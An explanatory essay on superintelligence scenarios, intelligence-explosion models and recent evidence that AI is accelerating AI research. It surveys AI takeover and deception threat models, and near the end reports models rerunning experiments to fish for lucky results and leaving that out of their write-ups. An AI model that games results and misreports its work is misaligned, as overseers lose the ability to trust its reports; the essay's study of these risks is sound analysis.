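# Superintelligence and human successors: who keeps control, how fast the change comes, and whether human values last

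## What are the main scenarios, and how do they differ?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In chess, a program running on an ordinary phone reliably beats the world champion. A superintelligence would have that kind of lead in science, business, persuasion and military planning as well.

Some writers expect a singularity, a point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee or steer. Others describe a takeover, in which AI systems seize control against people's will, or a peaceful succession by artificial descendants. These scenarios differ in how fast the change comes, whether people keep control, and whether human values last, though much of the literature conflates the last two.

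### Control, alignment and the persistence of values

Control means people's ability to set the aims of AI systems and of society, and to correct or reverse course. A taxi passenger has it in a small way, because she can name the destination, change her mind halfway and ask the driver to stop. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that most writing on the subject means control over the AI itself, whereas people ultimately care about a steady food supply, friendships or services that work. People might achieve their goals without commanding an AI directly. They might also lose their hold on the food supply because AI disrupted it, even if no machine had gained control. Control also comes in degrees, and one group may have it where another has lost it.

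Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people it should serve want or value. A builder who must finish a kitchen by Friday at a fixed price can meet both conditions with wiring that fails within a year, keeping to the contract even though his aims don't match the customer's. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal standing of AI, separates control, which is whether humans could contain or deactivate a system more capable than themselves, from alignment, which is whether its goals would stay consistent with human values. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by contrast, describes a narrow "control problem" of remaining in control of a superintelligent system and a wider one that includes alignment. Its example of what can go wrong is King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he wished for.

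The persistence of values is how much the things people care about still shape the future, whoever is in control. Parents, for example, don't control how their grown children live, but the children may keep many of their parents' values or none of them.

### Four kinds of outcome

Since control and persistence can vary separately, they give four broad kinds of future.

| | Most people's values persist | Most people's values do not persist |
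|---|---|---|
| **People keep control** | AI stays limited, or people can steer it | A few people rule through AI, or values drift |
| **People lose control** | People hand over to an aligned AI, or descendants inherit human values | An AI with alien aims takes over |

AI companies generally say they want the top-left scenario. In OpenAI's November 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This stated aim leaves open whether anyone can enforce such a limit.

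In the top right, much depends on which people have control. An AI perfectly aligned with one ruler is under human control but may serve nobody else. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes a slower route to harm, in which the controllers may begin with noble goals that turn, over a few generations, into goals that are horrible for humanity as a whole. A change in values that nobody chose is usually called value drift.

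*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, describes an imagined future that fits the bottom left. AIs improve themselves, act on their own goals and relate to us as we did to Homo erectus, but they behave like "benevolent gods" and provide unlimited abundance. People could reach this outcome by luck or through handover, which means deliberately giving an AI lasting authority over humanity's direction.

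The standard example of the bottom-right cell is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper-clip maximiser. In Tegmark's retelling, the machine kills humans only because it needs their atoms to make paper clips. Bostrom chose a silly goal to show that a system's intelligence doesn't limit how banal its goal can be. Humans could also lose control without being conquered. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step as institutions stop needing them, which could end in either of the bottom cells.

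One objection to separating control from values is that people value self-government itself, so a future in which they have lost control has already lost part of what they care about. This seems right, and it means that the bottom-left scenario, in which human values outlast human control, can never be a complete success by present human standards. The distinction still matters, because a world that preserves friendship, art, fairness and freedom from pain but ends self-rule is very different from one turned into paper clips.

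The four cells describe possibilities for comparison and imply nothing about how likely each one is.

### What speed changes

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* holds that its speed largely determines how hard a superintelligence would be to control. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, repeated until the goal is met. A faster takeoff leaves time for fewer rounds. If a government needed six months to discover a dangerous fault in an AI system and another year to act on it, it could complete the loop six times during a ten-year takeoff, but a one-year takeoff would end before the first correction. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* also warns that AI agents doing research could compress years of advances into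 months and outstrip human oversight.

The speed of takeoff also affects how many actors are still competing at the end. If two projects are six months apart, the follower stays close behind in a ten-year takeoff, but in a six-month takeoff the leader finishes by the time the follower starts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argues that in a rapid intelligence explosion, where AI doing AI research makes progress accelerate, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". How many actors remain matters a good deal for life afterwards. *Plan B for strong AI* (Bess, 2020) includes two fictional vignettes, one of life under a superintelligent hegemon and one of cooperative coexistence with superintelligent machines.

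A slow transition is not necessarily safer. Tegmark thinks several superintelligences controlled by rival humans would be unstable, because whoever believed they had the stronger one would be tempted to strike first, and the weaker side would be tempted to give up some control over its own machine to win.

The scenarios also differ in how long people have to reverse mistakes. While AI systems are still weak, people can switch them off, repeal a bad law or retrain a faulty model. A slow takeoff makes that period longer than a fast one does, but it also gives companies, armies and power grids more time to become dependent on systems that nobody then dares to turn off, so a slow change can be as hard to undo as a fast one.

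### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

The best-known list of outcomes is the twelve "aftermath" scenarios in Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. Conn (2017) summarised them in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. Tegmark's purpose was to ask people what they want. In his *Superintelligence survey* (2017), which accompanied the book and drew 14,866 answers in its first count, he urges readers not to ask passively what will happen, as if the future were settled. The placements in the table below are a reading of his descriptions, and the table is not his.

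| Scenario | What happens | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian utopia | No superintelligence; people abolish property and share a guaranteed income | Control kept, values persist |
| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence prevents any rival and otherwise interferes as little as possible | Control mostly kept, values persist |
| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use what it produces | Control kept; values depend on the controllers |
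| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans the relevant research for good | Control kept, values do not persist |
| Reversion | Humanity returns to pre-modern farming | Control kept, values do not persist |
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences coexist under property rights | Control lost, values partly persist |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society by strict rules that most people welcome | Control lost, values persist |
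| Protector god | A hidden AI looks after people while preserving their feeling of control | Control lost, values persist |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who regard them as worthy children | Control lost, values persist |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals | Both lost |
| Conquerors | AI gets rid of humanity | Both lost |
| Self-destruction | Humanity kills itself before building superintelligence | Both lost, though not to AI |

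Several of these are open to dispute. The Gatekeeper leaves people free to do anything except build a second superintelligence, and would erase researchers' memories if necessary to stop them. If control includes the power to reverse course, people have permanently lost control over that one question. The protector god is a clearer case of lost control. People would feel in charge, but they could feel that way without having any control. For example, the god might have given Hitler a stroke in the 1930s and let everyone think it was chance.

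One could argue for putting the libertarian utopia in the top row because its human-only zones govern themselves, but superintelligent AIs own most of the economy and no one can challenge them, so humans keep their property only as long as the AIs respect it. Tegmark doubts that this would last. Even AIs that kept to the rules could persuade people to sell their land, and together with falling birth rates this might drive humanity extinct within a few millennia. The egalitarian utopia, which he takes from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna*, is also unstable, because nothing in the story explains why its ever-improving technology stops short of superintelligence.

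The benevolent dictator lets people choose among sectors of the Earth devoted to art, knowledge, religion or pleasure, and fits everyone with a bracelet that can monitor, sedate or kill them. Life remains comfortable and diverse, but whether the label "values persist" fits depends on how much weight one gives to freedom and to many inhabitants' complaint that their lives feel pleasant but meaningless.

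Descendants is the hardest scenario to place. Each human receives a robotic child that adopts its parents' values, and humanity gradually dies out, content. Tegmark concedes that over billions of years the only difference from Conquerors is how the last human generations are treated and what they believe will happen after they are gone. The robot children might only pretend to share their parents' values until no humans are left. If so, the scenario belongs in the bottom right, and the last humans would have no way of telling. Tegmark also allows that conquerors might build a civilisation we would consider worthy, which would move that scenario some way to the left.

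The zookeeper scenario is hard to classify because Tegmark's own chapter summary counts it as "friendly AI". In one version, an AI designed to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy does so with virtual reality and drugs. The scenario is placed where it is because this preserves very little of what people care about.

The 1984 scenario has no ruling AI, but nobody in the system can change its rules, so it is doubtful whether any person controls it. Reversion, which also has no ruling AI, begins with an engineered pandemic that cuts the population to about 100 million. The survivors run their own affairs and may hold recognisably human values, but hardly anyone alive before the pandemic would have chosen their world.

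Eight of the twelve scenarios contain a lasting superintelligence, and people command it only in the enslaved god scenario. Globaia's *How It Could Go* maps 26 futures by human control and wellbeing, and most of them also involve surrendering control. These counts reflect what writers have thought worth imagining, so they aren't estimates of how likely each outcome is.

Tegmark says his list of twelve scenarios is incomplete. Its largest omission is speed, since it describes end states, most of which could follow either a fast or a slow takeoff. It also largely leaves out a world in which AI does most of the work but states, markets and rivalries carry on much as before.

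### Three doctrines

Amadori and colleagues do include that more ordinary world in their classification, which sorts experts' predictions instead of end states. They work at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, and Conjecture, an AI company. They drew on published statements by researchers, executives and policy writers.

Under the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence gains enough military and economic superiority to disarm everyone else easily. Automated research turns a small lead into an unbeatable one, which the leader uses to develop missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence, drone swarms, or cyberattacks that disable retaliation. This scenario assumes that the operators can control their AI. Under the extinction doctrine, AI advances at largely the same pace, with some forecasts putting superintelligence between 2026 and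 2029, but methods of control are not ready in time. This doctrine also covers scenarios in which humans are permanently subjugated or gradually cede power.

The replacement doctrine is about AI replacing human workers, not the human species. Its adherents expect states and the economy to survive, with people taking part at least as consumers or owners of capital. Most expect slower progress, though Amadori and colleagues also put Altman and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei here based on their essays, while noting that both predict dramatic advances within a few years. The predicted outcomes range from smooth retraining to near-total unemployment in which citizens lose political leverage because nobody needs their labour. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge across all three doctrines.

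In the table, dominance belongs in the top row, and its column depends on who wins and whether they stay accountable. The paper warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the AI overturns the government that built it. Replacement mostly falls in the top left, and extinction belongs in the bottom right. The bottom left is empty because no doctrine covers AI that escapes human control but still serves human values, although four of Tegmark's scenarios do. Perhaps few of the experts surveyed predict this outcome. But the paper also treats everything under the extinction heading as comparable in magnitude to extinction, and someone who would welcome worthy successors would reject that judgement. The paper also has no category for people deciding not to build superintelligence, as in Tegmark's 1984 and Reversion scenarios.

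The scheme shows how much the dominance and extinction doctrines have in common. Both usually rest on the expectation that AI will soon do most of the work of AI research, and do it ever faster. If that doesn't happen, a lead of a few months won't grow, and people will have longer to find out whether their methods of control work.

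## Why might AI progress speed itself up?

The idea that AI will do AI research, and do it ever faster, goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement.

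Many writers call Good's intelligence explosion the singularity, but the word has two other common meanings. Each meaning makes a different claim, and evidence for one claim is often not evidence for the others.

### Three claims with one name

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* helped to popularise the term, expects steady exponential acceleration. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each equal period, so each increase is larger than the last but the doubling time stays the same. Computer chips are the usual example. The best chips held 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022 (Thorstad 2024, *Against the singularity hypothesis*), an increase of about 25 doublings in fifty years.

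The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that once technology creates minds greater than ours, we reach a limit on what we can predict, "a point where our models must be discarded". Science-fiction writers who tried to work out in detail what technology would do noticed this problem early. They found "an opaque wall across the future", because nobody can write out the thoughts of a character far cleverer than themselves.

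Each claim could be true without the others. The growth in chips fits Kurzweil's claim, but human engineers did most of the design work, and the doubling was so regular that companies could plan around it. Vinge's wall could appear without an explosion if people slowly built one superhuman AI that was no good at designing a successor. Vinge thought computer networks, brain-computer interfaces or biology might also produce superhuman minds, so the wall might not require an AI.

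An intelligence explosion could begin with one software discovery, even after decades of stagnation. Its broad outcome might also be predictable. A beginner playing a chess program can't guess its moves but knows it will win, and people who knew a fast-improving AI's goals might likewise foresee the result. I. J. Good seems to have hoped that an intelligence explosion would be manageable. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge replied that such a machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

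Good also thought someone would probably build this machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that is little evidence against the mechanism, because it only starts to work once machines are good at research.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into an argument whose steps people can accept or reject one at a time. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. There are three premises:

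1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

Each carries the proviso "absent defeaters", meaning that certain obstacles don't arise. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion is much weaker than the claim that superintelligence will arrive within days of human-level AI.

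Chalmers has two reasons for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, a system of parts that obey physical laws, so people should eventually be able to make a brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should manage it faster. The philosopher John Searle has argued that a simulated brain might still have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence purely by what a system does, since a machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

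The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving doesn't make children more intelligent. Brain emulation isn't extendible on its own either, because a more accurate emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same person. Machine learning seems extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Rejecting the premise means accepting an odd coincidence, either that human intelligence is at or near the highest possible level or that our ability to create intelligence stops exactly at our own level.

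The third premise, Good's loop, relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the generation that designed it. After 49 generations, the newest system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designer. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

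Chalmers raises the halving case and thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He replies that a 10% gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%. He suggests that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet it made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. This comparison between two people is weak evidence for a claim about dozens of generations of AI systems.

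A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers doesn't count everything that could prevent a singularity as a defeater, because his argument would then amount to the claim that superintelligence will come unless it doesn't. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others involve motivation. People might lose interest in building AI+ or ban it, and an AI+ might decline to build a successor because it judged that doing so would not be in its interests.

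Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely defeaters. But when he asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US government might block AI+ because of its dangers, they agreed that it would not, since a foreign power would then probably get there first. Vinge argued more emphatically that competition would defeat any ban, even if every government feared the outcome. Neither shows that restraint is impossible, and someone can accept all three of Chalmers's premises and still think people will choose to stop.

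### A model of the loop

The proportionality thesis leaves open how long each step takes. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, addresses that question in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a model that economists use for technological progress. The paper applies the model to software alone, assuming that the stock of computer chips stays fixed and that AI does all the research.

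In its simplest version, one AI writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. Ideas then get harder to find. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If those later doublings take only three papers and four and a half, the three last 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and progress accelerates even though ideas are still getting harder to find. The tipping point comes when each doubling needs exactly twice as much research as the one before, because the number of AI researchers has also doubled.

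The general version depends on two numbers. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research labour the fixed stock of chips can supply. Research labour then grows in proportion to S.

- λ (lambda) is the return to labour. Twice as many researchers usually make less than twice the progress, partly because they duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling their number makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.
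- β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0.3, each doubling of S cuts the percentage improvement that the same researchers achieve in a month by about a fifth.

The percentage growth rate of S is then proportional to S^λ, for the extra labour, times S^(−β), for the harder ideas. Multiplying by S turns the percentage rate into the absolute one:

dS/dt = c × S^(1 + λ − β)

The constant c sets the initial speed. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates when the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. In the table, the first doubling always takes six months, and ten doublings make the software 1,024 times better.

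| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.81 times | 0.9 months | 28 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 times | 3.2 months | 45 months |
| equal to β | equal to λ | 1 | the same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.07 times | 11.2 months | 84 months |

The third row is Kurzweil's steady exponential, and Good's explosion needs r above 1. The cases are hard to tell apart early on. The second doubling takes 4.9 months in the top row and 6.4 months in the bottom one, and noisy measurements could easily hide that difference. But the tenth doubling takes twelve times as long in the bottom row as in the top one.

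The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2, as in the top row, but ten doublings take about 20 months instead of 28.

### Why the infinite endpoint is not a prediction

If the top row of the table continued forever, infinitely many ever-shorter doublings would fit into the first 32 months, and the software would then be infinitely good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave a starker version in a 1996 article that Chalmers quotes and Yudkowsky later marked obsolete. In this version, computing speed doubles after two years of work, but the AIs doing the work then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months and the next three, until speed becomes infinite four years after the start. In the equation, this is the case where λ is 1 and β is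 zero, so ideas never get harder to find.

The equation produces infinity because it holds λ and β constant forever, which no real process could do. Forethought expects some physical limit to what a fixed stock of chips can achieve. As software approaches that limit, r has to fall below 1 and eventually to zero, where no amount of research helps. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model that projected an infinite human population by 2026. Birth rates fell, so the actual population is a little over eight billion.

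So the model is useful only until its assumptions fail, and the equation doesn't determine when that happens. The limit might be just above human ability or far beyond it. Forethought argues that there is no good reason to expect it just above. Humans were the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, and it would be surprising if they were also nearly the cleverest possible. The first AI able to automate AI research will also probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests plenty of room for improvement.

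### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts the singularity hypothesis. He defines it as the claim that the intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond the average human's. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he finds the evidence weak.

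Thorstad's first worry about growth is that researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so keeping up the same pace of improvement took eighteen times the effort. Thorstad adds that the remaining problems are hard no matter who works on them, so replacing people with AI wouldn't remove the difficulty.

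This is a strong reply to Nick Bostrom, who in *Superintelligence* (2014) asked readers to suppose that roughly constant effort had been doubling the capacity of AI systems every 18 months. That amounts to setting β to zero in the equation. It is a much weaker reply to Forethought, whose model already includes diminishing returns. In that model, acceleration depends on whether the supply of research labour grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Transistor counts rose about three-million-fold while the required effort rose eighteen-fold. Had the supply of researchers grown in proportion to transistor counts, progress in chips would have accelerated enormously despite diminishing returns.

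It didn't grow like that, because transistors don't do research. Thorstad also questions what "intelligence" measures. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he finds implausible. He cites work on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. On this evidence, exponential growth in intelligence would need computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

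This evidence is limited because the shape of the curve depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady climb in rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player 800 points above should score about a hundred. Chalmers had already conceded that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one. Anyone who says that intelligence will explode therefore also has to name a scale on which the claim means something.

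Chalmers makes the argument without the word "intelligence". He needs only an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. Thorstad objects that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but worse at designing computers. That objection then loses much of its force, because the loop requires design ability. But this version of the argument leaves open how strongly that ability is linked to others. Chalmers finds the link more plausible for science than for happiness. An explosion in programming skill might not bring the same growth in political judgement or military skill.

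Forethought's model similarly avoids the problem by counting research labour. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, labour has doubled, whatever one thinks about intelligence. It is less clear that twice as many copies are twice as useful. In *rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author reply to critics of the hypothesis. A reader of the draft objected that identical copies lack the different training and ideas that new colleagues bring. The co-author answered with a thought experiment about a talented researcher called Ava. A company that keeps hiring people has to settle for weaker candidates, but every copy of Ava is as good as the first and can retrain in a new field. The reader accepted this for a few copies but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots. In the model's terms, they disagree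 about how far λ falls below 1.

Thorstad's other main objection is that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If nine-tenths of a job becomes instantaneous and the last tenth doesn't speed up, the whole job gets only ten times faster. Building chip factories and power stations takes time, and even software research needs chips to run experiments and months to train each new system.

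Forethought takes the last two bottlenecks seriously and lowers its estimate of r to allow for the fixed supply of chips, but it expects researchers to find ways round them. With more efficient software, each experiment needs less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also use small experiments in place of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. And if training becomes thirty times more efficient, a developer can train a system ten times larger in a third of the time. These workarounds are plausible, but nobody has shown that they would continue to offset the bottlenecks through ten doublings. Past progress in software may also have depended on the growing supply of chips, in which case it would slow down once that supply stopped growing.

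Even a firm bottleneck may allow a lot of change, since research that runs ten times faster does a decade's work in a year. Much therefore depends on how long the acceleration has to last. Thorstad says it must be sustained, because a short burst would resemble the growth of the world's population, which was impressive but led to no break in history. A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of his paper, replied that the break comes when humans are no longer the most intelligent agents in the world, and that a few days of explosive growth might be enough for that.

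Thorstad makes a good case against being confident that growth will continue through many orders of magnitude. His arguments are weaker against a shorter burst, and several later writers defend that more modest claim instead. *Rebooting the singularity* distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety.

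A short burst of fast progress doesn't require r to be above 1. Forethought works through a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so progress slows from the start, yet the software becomes about thirty times better in less than a year.

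## How fast is the change now, and how fast could it become?

At least one leading company now seems to be improving its AI about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and AI itself is probably the main cause. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen employees there.

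### What METR measured

The figure METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

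When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one sudden jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. That reading is much harder to defend when unreleased models are included.

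METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, doesn't explain the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Progress can also speed up without a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* describes an earlier acceleration that seems to correspond with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. People invented those models, and a single invention like that can raise the pace for a while. METR's baseline includes most of that period, so the recent doubling started from a pace that was already fast.

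Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, the company wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That may be the assessment's most important claim, but readers can't verify much of it.

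Anthropic's public and private statements about how much AI has sped up its research have differed. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two times, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

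However, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". The measurements also cover well-specified tasks, where a computer or an answer key can usually check the work. Even on these tasks, scores are becoming less informative as models approach full marks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

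### Why researchers may be ten times faster

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Cotra starts from the fact that models improve through both better software and more training compute. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to contribute three units, triple what it did before. If software had been contributing two-thirds of the total, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it.

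Software progress needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra compares her estimate to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than to each researcher having nine extra colleagues, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

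This estimate is sensitive to its inputs. If progress has sped up by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, the same reasoning with equal contributions gives software progress 1.8 times as fast and only about three times the labour. The staff's own reports can't settle the matter either. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, has modelled why researchers can write much more code without speeding up their research as much. Thorstad's bottleneck objection applies here too. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time, even instant coding can only double her overall speed. She might still write far more code, because she can now test ideas that weren't worth the trouble before.

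Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation has Claude leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of change. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But extrapolating from recent progress assumes that AI will soon master the parts of research that people still do. Other tests examine some of those parts directly.

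### Can AI choose good experiments?

Researchers call the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results "research taste". *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured the experimental part of this ability on eight open-ended tasks of the kind AI companies work on. The model being tested proposed experiments and drew conclusions. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments, so that a model couldn't do well just by being a better programmer. Each run ended after 40 hours of work on one high-end chip or 120 hours of real time, whichever came first.

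The study recruited 24 human experts and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task. The strongest of the twenty models, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the experts with 2.3 times less computing power (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and a run cost about a thirtieth as much. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that.

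The models' final scores, however, kept improving at the old rate, doubling about every 14.6 months. Both trends can be right because after many experiments, further ones usually add little, so a model whose results are only slightly better can match an expert's final score much sooner. The three-month doubling describes how quickly models are learning to save computing power, not how quickly their discoveries are getting better.

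TasteVal gives every model a problem that someone has already chosen, and models seem to be worse at choosing problems themselves, which they would have to do to automate research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared the answers with experienced researchers' preferences. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for random guessing. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar gap in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of taste, since an unpopular proposal can turn out to be the important one.

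### Can AI invent a new method?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested two models on a whole research project. Epoch asked each model to invent a technique for the later stages of AI training, with 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. It then compared the results with those of a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. In that paper's technique, an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

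OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's figure could be put at 35% on a generous assessment, but its method slowed training considerably, and part of the improvement came from rerunning nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Both models did this, and their records show they recognised it would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. If people have to check every result this carefully, they lose much of the time that AI saves them.

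Two newer models had already learned the human method from their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several experiments had discouraging results. Neither fully matched the original. Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with ideas and implementing them both remain bottlenecks.

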